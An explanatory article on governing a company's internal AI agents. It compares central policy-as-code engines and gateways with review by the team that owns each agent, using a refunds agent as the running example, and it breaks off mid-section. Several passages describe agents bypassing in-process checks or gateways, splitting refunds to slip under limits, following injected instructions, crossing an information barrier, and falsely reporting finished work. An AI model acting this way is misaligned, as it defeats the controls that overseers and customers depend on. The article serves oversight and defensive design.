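# Central Policy Libraries and Per-Team Review for Governing a Company's Internal AI Agents

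## Internal AI agents and the three kinds of team that oversee them

An internal AI agent is an AI system that an organization runs for its own work and that chooses and takes actions through software tools. Companies use these agents to answer staff questions, sort IT tickets, draft reports, change code and handle customer complaints. Uber has more than 1,500 active in a month, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. Because agents act on real systems, companies need people to decide what each one may do and to notice when it does something else. People disagree about whether this work should fall to one central group, the team that owns the agent, or some mixture of the two. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how an agent carries out a task.

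### One refund, step by step

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other components: written instructions, memory, tools that let the agent affect other systems, protocols for reaching those tools, and controls and logs.

In an invented example, an online shop's payments team owns a refunds agent that can read customer records, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

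The agent's software gives the model the customer's message and the payments team's standing instructions, such as to refund damaged goods within 30 days. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to another system, in this case for the record of her order. The model cannot open the database itself, so the ordinary software around it carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input: one kettle, $40, delivered six days ago. The model then requests a $40 refund with another tool call. After the payment system confirms the refund, the model calls the email tool to tell the customer. The task ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another call.

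Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. A company can also send all tool calls through a gateway, a single point where software can check and log them. Software can block a call after the model requests it and before the tool acts, for example stopping a refund before any money moves.

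### Why an agent is harder to oversee than a script

The company could have written an ordinary program to look up the order, compare the dates and pay the refund. A reviewer could read that program and trace every route through it, but nobody writes the agent's route in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the sequence of steps an execution path and point out that the model picks each step as it goes, so the same agent may take different paths on the same task. It might look up the customer's earlier refunds first, email her to ask for a photograph, or refund the postage as well.

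Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much this happens. Six models each ran 19 tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the model. The choice and order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order. The arguments, which are the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, overlapped less, at 0.69, and on vague tasks the overlap fell to 0.52. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments mostly did no harm, since many were as trivial as a capital letter in a name. This finding is less reassuring for a refunds agent, because its arguments include an amount of money.

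Newer models can still complete a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, and gave each model 20 attempts at each task. An attempt passed only if the records ended in the right state with no stray changes. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, passing 66.5% of individual attempts but passing all 20 on only 47.5% of tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B passed at least once on 89% of tasks and every time on 11%. So a payments team learns much less from a few successful trials of an agent than from the same trials of a script. In some failures, the model changed the wrong record and then reported that it had finished.

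Permissions are a separate difficulty. An agent has no authority of its own and acts on somebody's behalf with credentials that someone gave it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes an enterprise agent as a principal, the security term for anything that can hold an identity and act under it, working on the company's systems with the company's credentials. The wider the agent's permissions, the more systems, teams or customers one mistake can affect.

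*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from four other countries, warns that organizations often grant agents too much access at the design stage. One result is the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person uses a trusted agent to do something they could not do directly. At the invented company, a support worker with no right to issue refunds might get one issued by asking the refunds agent. It may be hard to work out afterwards who was behind the refund. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) reports that when agents at Uber passed work to other agents, the systems at the end of the chain received only a request from a generic service, with no record of the agent or the person it was acting for.

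Permissions that look harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a customer's message hides an instruction (a prompt injection) to look up someone else's record and email it to an outside address. The refunds agent is allowed to read records and send email. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violation here is in the sequence of actions, which a plain list of permitted tools cannot catch.

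### The duties to divide

Oversight of an agent is several jobs, and one team need not hold them all.

- Keeping the agent registry, the organization's record of which agents exist, who owns them and what they may use. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would also have it hold each agent's business purpose and the date of its next review. An agent in use that the organization has not registered or approved is a shadow agent.
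- Issuing identities and permissions. Someone must decide whether the refunds agent can read every customer record or only those with an open complaint.
- Writing the rules, for instance that a person must approve any refund over $200. A company can write these as policy as code, in a form that a computer can evaluate and that engineers keep under version control and test like software.
- Reviewing agents before launch and after changes. Since results vary from run to run, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated tests, possibly more of them where mistakes cost more, and for minimum scores that the reviewers set before testing starts.
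- Watching agents run, which means reading logs and alerts closely enough to notice that refunds to one address have tripled since Monday.
- Responding to incidents: stopping the agent, finding the wrong refunds, recovering what the company can, and telling the people affected.
- Retiring agents, above all by revoking their credentials. In Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, the company's IT organization explains that it deletes an employee's own agents when the employee leaves, and that it ties the life of a team's agent to the team's confirming that it remains accountable for it.

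The jobs depend on one another. For example, someone who writes the $200 rule but never sees the logs will not learn that it delays every legitimate refund on a washing machine.

### What each team knows, and what it gets credit for

A product team builds or owns an agent and uses its results; here, that is the payments team. A platform team runs the shared tools that other teams use to build and operate software. A security team is responsible for protecting systems and data across the organization. In IMDA's illustration of how a company might allocate the work, product teams design, build, test and monitor agents, while cybersecurity teams set baseline guardrails, attack the systems to find weaknesses, and respond to incidents. The illustration has no separate platform team, but IMDA wants every agent's identity to come from one central system, which some team would have to run.

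IMDA's lists cover duties but not what each team gains or loses by doing them well. Readers have to infer that from the work, and it will differ between companies.

The payments team handles refunds, so it knows that returns jump in January, that some suppliers' goods break more often than others', and how much a week's delay angers customers. It is less likely to know how an attacker would exploit the complaints form. If its managers judge it by how quickly it settles complaints, it has a reason to launch the agent early and to loosen a rule that gets in the way. But it may also have to explain the losses when the agent pays out wrongly, which gives it a reason to be careful.

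A security team sees attacks and near misses from all over the company, but has little idea whether a $300 refund is unusual. It will probably be blamed if an agent leaks customer records and get no credit for the hours the agent saved. The team therefore loses little by refusing or delaying an agent, even when the company loses a lot.

The platform team knows how agents connect to other systems and which problems recur across teams. It is also well placed to notice when agents conflict. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The owners of either agent, looking only at their own, might take a while to find the cause. A platform team tends to get credit when other teams adopt its tools and the tools keep running. This gives it reason to build what most teams need, so a payments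 team with unusual needs may wait a long time for a feature no other team wants.

### Reviewing an agent and checking an action

Reviewing an agent means examining its instructions, tools, permissions and test results and deciding whether it may run. People do this before launch, and ideally again whenever someone changes the agent. Checking an action means deciding, while the agent is running, whether a particular tool call may go ahead, such as a refund of a specific amount after a specific series of steps.

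A busy agent makes too many calls for people to read, so software has to do most of the checking. A policy engine is the program that evaluates a proposed action against the rules and returns a decision, such as allow, refuse, or ask a person. The enforcement point is the place in the software where the action then stops or goes through, and a gateway can serve as one. The agent should not be able to bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues count this arrangement as a guarantee only if no action can run without passing through the policy engine, because an agent that chooses when to consult the engine may skip the call.

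Kaptein and colleagues separate rules that can be checked once, before a task starts, from rules that must be checked while the agent works. The engine can check in advance whether the refunds agent has a registered owner and a stated purpose, because the answer depends only on the agent. Whether an email may leave the company can depend on what the agent has read in the past minute, which no reviewer can know at launch. The scheme is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They would also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each agent's definition at registration, so that a rewritten instruction or an added tool causes a mismatch and forces a new registration.

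Permissions can also become outdated. If software checks them only at start-up and reuses the result, an attacker who later takes over a component inherits the old approval. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. The attacker gets in through a third-party scheduling component, reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Approval in advance is even harder for short-lived agents. *Five Primitives* notes that an agent may exist for a single task, and predicts that if a person must register each agent first, staff will either skip registration or run agents outside the control altogether.

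Review is still needed. A rule can keep every refund under $200 and still allow ten thousand refunds the company never owed, because the payments team's instructions misstated the returns policy. Someone who checked the instructions against the policy might have caught the error in five minutes.

The choice between review and action checks is also separate from the choice of who is in charge. For example, the payments team could write its own limits for the policy engine to apply to each call, and the security team could do the review before launch. In practice, people tend to argue for one of three main combinations of these choices. Supporters of a central policy library want one group to maintain a set of policy-as-code rules that software enforces on every agent in the organization. Supporters of per-team review want the team that owns an agent to examine and approve it and any changes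 to it. Supporters of a shared platform want product teams to run their own agents on common infrastructure with built-in identity, logging and company-wide minimum rules.

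## The case for a central policy library

Supporters of a central policy library have in mind software older than AI agents. Companies first used it to control which people and programs could reach their internal systems.

### Rules kept apart from programs

Suppose the online shop had no agents, only four ordinary programs that could pay refunds: the website, the call-centre screen, the warehouse system and a monthly clean-up job. Each has its own line of code that stops refunds over $200. When the finance director lowers the limit to $150, engineers have to find and change four lines, perhaps in three programming languages, and release four programs. If they miss one, it may be months before anybody notices.

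Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine meant to end this kind of duplication. ("Agent" here has its older meaning of a small program that runs in the background. OPA contains no AI.) Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* explains that programmers often write policy directly into the service it governs. OPA's developers wanted the people responsible for a policy to be able to read, change and distribute it without rebuilding the service. Styra, the company where OPA's creators worked, gives a more practical reason in *Open Policy Agent Moved to CNCF Incubating Status*. The creators saw businesses keeping their policies in wikis, PDFs and emails while too many teams released too many services for anyone to keep up.

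Open Policy Agent (OPA) began around 2016. In spring 2018 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that also hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines (CNCF, 2018). CNCF grades its projects as sandbox, incubating or graduated. OPA entered the sandbox, moved to incubation a year later (CNCF, 2019), and graduated in February 2021 after two outside security audits. According to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021), its maintainers then came from Google, Microsoft, VMware and Styra, and its users included Goldman Sachs and T-Mobile. In August 2025 OPA's creators and many of their Styra colleagues joined Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its cloud services. They wrote on the Open Policy Agent site that the project would stay with CNCF under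 the same governance and licence, and that the maintainers who moved would keep their roles.

Netflix was an early company-wide user. *Distributed Authorization System* (Mehta and Sandall, 2018) describes a system that controlled what employees, contractors, batch jobs and services could do with web services, message queues, server logins and encryption keys. Staff set rules in a web portal without seeing the rule language. Other software combined the rules with company data, such as who reported to whom, and sent the result to a small decision program beside each service. The service checked with this program before allowing a request. Basic decisions took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

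Mehta and Sandall use a payroll service as their example. Employees may read their own salary and the salaries of people who report to them, a reporting job may read everyone's, and the performance-review application may change everyone's. Netflix's experience is good evidence that one company can run the same kind of check over many kinds of system without slowing them much. It is weaker evidence about safety, since Mehta and Sandall give no figures for incidents before or after Netflix adopted the checks.

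### One refund through the engine

In the invented shop, the model answers the message from the customer with the cracked kettle by making a tool call for a $40 refund. The shop sends all tool calls through a gateway, which is the enforcement point. The gateway holds the call and sends the policy engine a short structured description that lists the agent, the tool and the amount. The gateway should take the agent's identity from its credentials, not from the model's text, because a model can produce any name.

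The engine already has the rules in memory. In Rego, OPA's rule language, the $200 rule could look like this:

```
package agents.refunds

default decision := "refuse"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.agent == "refunds-agent"
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount <= data.refund_limit
}

decision := "ask" if {
    input.agent == "refunds-agent"
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount > data.refund_limit
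}
```

- The `package` line gives the rules an address, so that the gateway can request a decision from this set and no other.
- The `default` line sets the answer for any call that matches neither of the blocks under it. A refund request with no amount ends up here, and so does one from an unknown agent.
- `decision := "allow" if {` opens a rule. The decision is "allow" if every line inside the braces is true.
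- The two lines after it check the agent and the tool. `input` is the description that the gateway sent.
- `input.amount <= data.refund_limit` compares the amount with a figure that OPA stores as data, apart from the rule. The finance team can change the limit without touching the logic.
- The last block repeats the checks for amounts over the limit and returns "ask".

The kettle costs $40, so every line in the first block is true, the engine returns "allow", and the gateway passes the call to the payment system. A $450 refund for a washing machine would produce "ask", and the gateway would hold the call until a person approved it. The engine only returns a decision, and the gateway enforces it. Mehta and Sandall stress this separation, which means a correct rule is useless if the gateway's programmers forgot to handle "ask".

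The rule also has a hole. If the model splits the $450 into three refunds of $150, each one passes.

After each decision, OPA can send a record to a central store. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, the record includes a unique identifier, the version of the rules in force, the input, the result and the time. For the kettle, an auditor could later find the $40, the word "allow" and the version of the rule that produced it. OPA can remove sensitive fields, such as a customer's email address, before sending the record. If a company caps how many records OPA may log per second, OPA drops the excess, so a team that relies on the log as evidence should watch for gaps.

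Cedar is another language for such rules. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, whose own design borrows heavily from it, class Rego as general-purpose and Cedar as a language for authorization, the question of who may do what. A Cedar rule for small refunds is close to a sentence:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"refunds-agent",
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
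    resource
)
when { context.amount <= 200 };
```

The principal is whoever is acting, the action is the tool call, and `resource` with nothing after it means any order. The `when` line adds the condition on the amount. A narrow language is easier for software to analyse, for example to find two rules that contradict each other. But Cedar returns only allow or deny, so something else has to supply the "ask". Raghav and colleagues solve this with an engine that returns a decision and a list of obligations, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit entry.

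### Inside the agent, beside it, or in its path

The shop put its engine behind a gateway, but it had other options, and they differ in how well the checks keep working if the agent misbehaves.

A company can build the engine into each agent as a library. This is the fastest arrangement because a check is a call from one part of a program to another. The company can add rules while the agent is running, but fixing the engine takes longer because every product team has to rebuild and release its agent. The bigger drawback is that the check runs under the agent's own authority. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write and run code could write code that bypasses a check in its own process, and that nobody can audit or update such a check independently of the agent. This risk is remote for a refunds agent with three fixed tools but serious for an agent that writes software.

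Netflix chose to run the policy engine as a separate process beside each service. Each check stays on the same machine, so it is fast and keeps working when the network fails. A platform team can update the engine without changing the agent. If the operating system gives the two programs different privileges, the agent also cannot edit the rules. But some code still has to query the engine and enforce its decision. If that code is part of the agent, an agent that can alter its own code can skip the check. Running one engine per agent also uses more memory and leaves more engines to maintain.

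Zalando, an online fashion retailer, embedded Open Policy Agent (OPA) in Skipper, the proxy through which requests reach its applications. Jungsbluth and Szücs (2024), in *Open Policy Agent in Skipper Ingress*, explain that decisions made there add no extra network trip, and their team judged this setup cheaper than running an engine for every application. To keep the proxy from running out of memory, the team capped the size of rule files and the memory available for tasks such as reading the body of a request. Evaluating rules also takes processing power, so they generally scale up the proxies that use OPA. Skipper handles up to two million requests a second, but OPA checks only some of them because Zalando turns it on just for applications that opt in. So far those have mostly been applications for employees and partners, which tend to have more complicated access rules.

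A gateway suits a central library best. It keeps the rules and the code that enforces them outside the environment where the agents run, so the platform team has a few gateways to update instead of a thousand agents. A slightly slower check matters little, because a language model often takes a second or more to choose its next step. Kaptein and colleagues expect checks to take modest time by comparison, even with a hundred or so rules, though they did not measure it.

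The protection works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. If the refunds agent holds the payment system's password and can open its own network connections, it can pay a refund without going through the gateway. The company therefore has to keep the credentials from the agent or block its other connections. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that complete coverage is a design assumption they have not proved. They recommend confining or removing the ability to run code in high-risk agents. A gateway also cannot check work that doesn't pass through it. If an agent runs a script that reads a thousand customer records and summarizes them in a table, the gateway can check the request for the records and the email that sends the table out, but not what the script did in between.

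A gateway can also fail, so the company must decide in advance whether agents will then stop or continue without its controls. Kaptein and colleagues say agents must stop wherever a regulator requires those controls. The comparison of central and local mistakes covers how much damage a central fault does.

### How a new limit reaches every agent

Suppose fraud rises and the finance director wants to cut the refund limit from $200 to $50 today. An engineer edits one number, a colleague reviews the edit, and automated tests check it. Software then compresses the rules and data into a file called a bundle and puts it on a server.

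Each engine checks that server regularly, every 10 to 20 seconds in the sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*. If nothing has changed, the server sends a short reply without a file. A company can also have the server hold each request open until there is something new, which reduces delay and traffic. The engine loads the new bundle without restarting and applies it at once. With the sample settings, the $50 limit would reach every agent in well under a minute, without any work by product teams. For a few seconds, some engines would apply the old limit while others applied the new one.

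Anybody who could swap the file on the server could rewrite the rules for the whole company, so OPA supports signed bundles. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a private key. The engine checks the signature with a matching public key, which the company installs separately. If a fingerprint is wrong, the engine keeps its old rules and reports the failure. This protection is optional, and an engine with no public key in its settings will load an unsigned bundle.

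OPA can also save the last good bundle to disk, so an engine can restart while the server is down. Zalando placed its bundles in Amazon's S3 storage service, so its engines need only S3 and can keep working if the software that manages the rules fails. But an engine cut off from updates keeps applying old rules. In the fraud example, it would still allow refunds of up to $200, and the company would find out only if someone was watching the engines' status reports.

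A central library spreads a bad rule as quickly as a good one. Kaptein and colleagues advise first running each new rule in a flag-only mode, in which the engine records the actions it would have blocked but lets them proceed.

### Rules that depend on what has already happened

So far the argument for a central library has been about convenience. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy make a stronger one: some rules cannot work unless somebody keeps track of all the agents together. They express a rule as a function:

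π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and whatever the company has registered about it, such as its owner and purpose. P is the path of steps the agent has completed on this task, and s is the step it now proposes. Σ (sigma) is the set of facts about the organization's agents as a whole, such as which of them have read which kinds of data and which have passed work to one another. The function returns the probability that taking the step would break the rule, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). It must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same answer and an auditor can recompute any decision.

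An ordinary permission list is a simpler kind of rule that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it misses harmful sequences of permitted steps. A written instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than $200", is not a rule in this sense, because it makes a large refund less likely but does not block one.

A rule that takes account of the path can fix the gap in the Rego example by adding up refunds on the same order. The first $150 refund passes, but the second brings the total to $300, so it goes to a person. In practice, the engine would keep a few running values for each task, such as the total refunded, the most sensitive data seen so far and whether a person has approved anything, rather than reread the whole history each time.

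Some of the rules give graduated scores. In one of them, the company labels its data by sensitivity, and an email to an outside address scores the highest level the agent has touched divided by the top of the scale. If the agent has read a level 3 record on a scale of 5, the email scores 0.6. If it has read nothing sensitive, the same email scores 0. When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores like this:

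v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The company then chooses the values of v at which the engine allows a step, pauses it for a hint or a human decision, or ends the task.

The formula gives the chance of breaking at least one rule only if the rules are independent and their scores are true probabilities, and neither assumption is safe. Another sample rule limits the length of a task, and its score rises steadily to 1 at the maximum number of steps. An agent ten steps into a limit of twenty would score 0.5, although it has broken nothing. Combined with the 0.6 for the email, that gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Small scores also add up, so ten rules at 0.05 each give 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of rules could block actions no single rule would block. They also say that current scores measure seriousness, not probability, because nobody has enough logged tasks on which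 people have marked the real violations. They expect most rules in use to give a plain yes or no, which would avoid much of this problem.

The scheme also has a company-wide goal, which favours central control more directly than the formula does. The goal is to get as much useful work as possible from all the company's agents while keeping the expected number of violations under a set budget. Blocking everything would meet the budget but produce no work. A payments team can weigh useful work against violations for its own agent, but it cannot tell how much of the company's budget the other teams have used.

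### The information barrier

Their clearest example comes from finance. A bank's advisers may know about a takeover before the public does, and the bank must keep that knowledge away from its traders. This separation is called an information barrier. The bank has an advisory agent on one side and a trading agent on the other, and each follows its own rules. With some details filled in, the failure could go like this:

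1. The advisory agent opens a file on a pending takeover. This is its job, and its rules allow it.
2. It asks the trading agent to summarize recent activity in the same industry. Its rules let it pass work to other agents.
3. The trading agent looks through its own records and replies. It has never opened a deal file, and its rules let it answer requests from inside the bank.
4. The advisory agent now has information from both sides of the barrier.

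Each agent followed its own rules, but together they broke the bank's. With a shared record, the engine records at step 1 that the advisory agent has accessed deal data. At step 2 it reads that entry, detects that the proposed request involves the trading side, and returns 1, so the request is never sent.

In the example Kaptein and colleagues give, the advisory agent's owners could have applied this rule from that agent's path alone, although the paper says nobody could. The agent's own history includes both the deal file and the request to the trading agent, so a rule could have caught the combination, provided the owners knew which side of the barrier every other agent was on. The case for a shared record is stronger when a third agent is in the middle. If an agent that prepares meetings asks the advisory agent for a briefing and then asks the trading agent for figures, its owners see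 two ordinary requests. Only a record that follows the deal data from one agent to the next would show the problem. Kaptein and colleagues want labels that track data in this way to be passed back when one agent does work for another, but they leave open how much else should be passed back with them.

Kaptein and colleagues have no experiments to support the scheme, and two of them, Kaptein and Khan, hold positions at Kyvvu, a company that sells an engine of this kind. They acknowledge that the product's shared record can lag when many agents act at once, so the advisory agent's request might go out before the note about the deal file arrives. They also assume that agents do not plan around the checks by taking steps that each score low but together do something forbidden. They thought this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but they call it fragile.

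Even if fully accepted, the example supports a narrower conclusion than some advocates draw from it. The bank needs one shared record and one rule about the barrier, but it does not follow that the same group should write the rule about refunds.

### One record and one change

A central library also keeps uniform records. Suppose a regulator asks the shop which agents sent customer data outside the company in March, and under what rules. With one engine and one log format, an analyst can answer with a search. If forty teams built their own checks, the analyst has to collect logs in different formats from each team, and some teams will have kept none. Because the engine always makes the same decision given the same inputs, an auditor can also check whether it handled a disputed refund correctly by rerunning the rule as it stood that day.

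To make that possible, the company has to store the inputs, so the audit log accumulates the data the rules are meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving auditors easy access to the decisions and restricting access to the stored inputs to investigations.

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) would take central control further. An agent submits a proposal instead of calling a tool directly, and software checks the proposal against the rules and the current state of the company's systems. If the proposal passes, the software issues a temporary identity that can perform only that action. A cryptographically linked record ties together the proposal, the decision, the limits and the outcome. He and Yu argue that an agent can have every permission it needs and still be wrong. For example, it might delete a database that looks unused but that another service depends on. They report that the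 system settled conflicts between agents consistently and contained destructive actions, but they were testing their own project, partly in a simulation.

The other half of this argument is about changes. Raghav and colleagues, who work for SuperAgentX AI, a vendor in this field, describe companies that spread their controls over identity systems, model filters, workflow tools and compliance software. People in these companies write the same rule several times, and the systems enforce the copies unevenly. The paper describes this problem without measuring it, but the description matches the experience of the shop with four refund programs. Agents make the problem worse because teams can create them so quickly.

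Staffing is another argument for a central library, since few companies have enough security specialists to put one in every product team. In a talk listed in OWASP's *Policy as Code for Applications at Scale* (2025), Zalando engineers said that rules as code are easy to start with in a single application but much harder to offer across thousands of applications and hundreds of teams. They listed leverage for security teams among the benefits. Istio's *Can Your Platform Do Policy?*, from an open-source networking project, argues more generally that some features are best built once and offered to everyone.

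Some management consultancies support central control. Bain argues that most companies control AI through documents and meetings, which cannot keep pace with hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. "A rule enforced by the platform applies to every agent, every time," its consultants write, whereas a document applies only when somebody remembers to look at it. BCG recommends a single layer of control above all the platforms on which a company builds agents. This layer would stop an unregistered agent as soon as it tried to use a company system, rather than leaving it to be found in a review months later.

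Both firms advocate this approach and advise companies on this kind of work. BCG's main case is a drug company with hundreds of agents, where separate controls on each platform had led to duplicated work, inconsistent standards and unclear costs. BCG describes the 12-month plan that followed but does not report how many incidents occurred before and after it. BCG says setup time fell from weeks to a day, but launching agents faster does not show that they do less harm.

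### What a central group does not know

The obvious objection is that a security team knows little about refunds and loses little when a rule holds up honest customers.

Supporters' first answer is that a central rule can look up local knowledge instead of containing it. Netflix's payroll rule let managers read the salaries of people who reported to them. The engine took the names from the company's employee records, so the rule's author did not have to know who managed whom. Similarly, the shop's security team could require approval for refunds above a product's usual price and leave the payments team to keep the list of prices. This answer works well when the knowledge is a fact that someone can record and keep up to date, but less well when it is a feel for which complaints sound false.

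They also say that the central group should leave most decisions alone. BCG would separate the layer that controls agents from the layer on which teams build them. The central group handles identity, registration and access to company systems, and teams choose their own technology and decide what their agents are for. Zalando's platform team likewise runs the engine while application teams write the rules for their own applications. (How to combine company-wide and local rules is a subject of its own.)

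Another answer is to have risk staff and teams work together early. Bain reports that the companies making the fastest progress place a risk specialist in each priority team and involve the central risk staff before anyone needs their approval, so that they already know the work. BCG's drug company began with its most important platforms, whose teams were at first the most opposed to central control, and had those teams help design the common approach. Kaptein and colleagues add that a central group can supply templates, such as "actions of this type need approval above this amount", which someone who understands the business can fill in without knowing how to program. Turning a written policy into exact rules is often harder than filling in a template, though.

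Finally, the flag-only mode lets a central group find its mistakes before they hurt anyone. The security team can run a proposed rule against last week's refunds and see, for example, that it would have stopped 300 of them. It then has to ask the payments team how many of those were legitimate.

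## The case for review by the team that owns the agent

Supporters of per-team review would consult the payments team first. Suppose the refunds agent starts refusing refunds to customers who describe a toaster as "dead on arrival", because the model treats the phrase as a complaint about late delivery. Each refusal complies with the central rules, and a security analyst reading the log would see nothing odd. Someone who has handled complaints for a year would spot the mistake after two or three messages.

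The payments team will probably also be the first to hear about a fault in the agent, because customers who don't get their money write again, and their messages go to the people who deal with refunds. The team knows what last week's complaints looked like, so it can tell the agent's mistakes from a bad batch of toasters. Wrong refunds also come out of the team's budget, and its members have to apologize to the customers the agent wrongly refused.

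### Teams that run what they build

Until about 2001, Amazon's website was one large program on top of shared databases. In a 2006 ACM Queue interview, *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, Amazon's chief technology officer said the program's parts were so entangled that nobody clearly owned any of them. Amazon broke the program into hundreds of services and gave each one a team that decided what it should do, built it and kept it running, an arrangement Vogels described as "You build it, you run it." Under the usual arrangement, developers would have handed finished software to a separate operations department and forgotten about it.

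Vogels thought quality improved because developers had daily contact with the running software and with customers. Many employees also had to spend time with customer service every two years, listening to calls and answering emails. For agents, the same principle would mean that whoever writes the refunds agent's instructions also reads its logs and is on call when it fails, including on weekends.

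Vogels was describing his own company and gave no figures. Amazon, the best-known example of team ownership, also kept some central control. The teams' freedom depended on a strict company-wide rule that a service could reach another service's data only through that service's published interface, never by opening the database directly. Developers chose their own tools, but Amazon gave them incentives to connect to its monitoring system.

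### Reviewing the refunds agent

A sound review starts with what the builder provides. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries, all with experience of reviewing code, about changes written by AI. Most did not reject such changes on principle, but their willingness to spend time on one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, a person who would answer questions, and a named owner afterwards. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work instead, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". The same list would make a good cover sheet for an agent, although the survey answers are about code and partly about imagined cases.

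The payments engineer who built the refunds agent therefore begins by writing down its purpose, which is to settle complaints about damaged or missing goods within 30 days of delivery and to pass cases involving suspected fraud or gift cards to a person. The reviewer, a colleague who used to handle refunds by hand, compares this description with the agent's instructions and the shop's returns policy. The reviewer should also ask whether an ordinary program could do the job.

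Next they go through the tools and permissions, and the builder has to give a reason for each. The payment tool can send money to any card, but the agent only needs to refund the card that paid. The email tool can write to anyone, but the agent only needs to write to the address on the order. The records tool can open every customer's file, but the agent only needs the file of the person complaining. If each tool is limited to what the agent needs, a hidden instruction to email another customer's record to an outside address would fail, because the agent could neither open the record nor send it there.

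Then come the test cases. Old complaints are a good source, because the team already knows how they should have ended.

| Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Kettle arrived cracked, $40, delivered six days ago | One refund of $40 and one email |
| The same kettle, delivered 31 days ago | No refund, and an explanation of the policy |
| Washing machine, $450 | The agent asks a person, and does not split the refund into smaller ones |
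| The customer sends the same complaint twice | One refund |
| "It's broken, sort it out," from a customer with three recent orders | The agent asks which order |
| "My manager has already approved $900" | The agent ignores the claim and follows the policy |

The reviewer checks the payment records after each test, since an agent can report success after changing the wrong record. The team also has to run each case many times, because an agent that gets a case wrong one time in ten still has a 12% chance of passing it 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰). With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Fifty runs may be too many for the question about which order, but not for the washing machine case.

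The reviewer then tries to cheat the agent. The payments team will think of the customer who claims a refund for a broken kettle every month and the support worker who wants a refund for a friend, but it is less likely to think of instructions to the model hidden in white text on a white background. For each trick that works, the builder makes a fix and adds a test.

The reviewer, who must be someone other than the builder, then approves or refuses, and the team stores the decision with the reviewer's name, the date and the exact version of the agent.

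The approval covers only the reviewed version. If the team switches to a new model, it should repeat every test, because another model may treat the same instructions differently. For the same reason, it should lock the model version where the supplier allows it. If someone edits the instructions, the reviewer reads the edit and the team reruns all the tests, including those that seem unrelated. If the agent gets a new tool, or an existing tool gets a new feature, the team checks permissions and possible misuse again. The agent can also become wrong when nobody has changed it, for instance because the shop has shortened its returns period to 14 days. A stored fingerprint of the agent's definition would reveal an edited instruction but not a new returns policy, so the team should also set a date for the next review.

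### Security specialists inside teams

The payments team could have a security specialist work alongside it to cover the attacks it wouldn't think of. The specialist would be there when someone first suggests giving the agent an email tool, instead of first seeing the finished design a month later. The specialist would also learn how refunds work while teaching the team how attackers think.

The best-known figures come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys people who build and run software and has been part of Google since 2018. In its 2018 annual report, *Accelerate*, the lowest-performing group took weeks to carry out security reviews and make the resulting changes, while the best group took days. The best group spent 5% of its time fixing security problems, compared with 10% for the lowest. DORA recommended that security staff help design applications,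 review all major features, and approve libraries in advance for developers to use.

These groups also differed in many other ways, and DORA measured whether companies built security into everyday development, not where the specialists sat. There seems to be no good measurement of the effect of placing specialists in teams. Specialists are also scarce. DORA cites an estimate by James Wickett of the security company Signal Sciences that large companies have about one security person for every 100 developers. With eight developers to a team, each specialist would serve about a dozen teams. A specialist could still help the payments team with permissions and misuse every few weeks, but somebody in the team would have to learn to do the rest. The specialist should probably keep reporting to the security team, because otherwise the manager who wants the agent launched would also decide the specialist's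 pay rises.

### What happened when outsiders approved changes

DORA's findings on change approval are the strongest research that supporters of per-team review can cite. Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the team, to approve changes to important software. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes how an engineer at Morgan Stanley needed three tickets, a change request and 81 steps to deploy one line of code. One of the article's authors runs a company that sells change-tracking tools.

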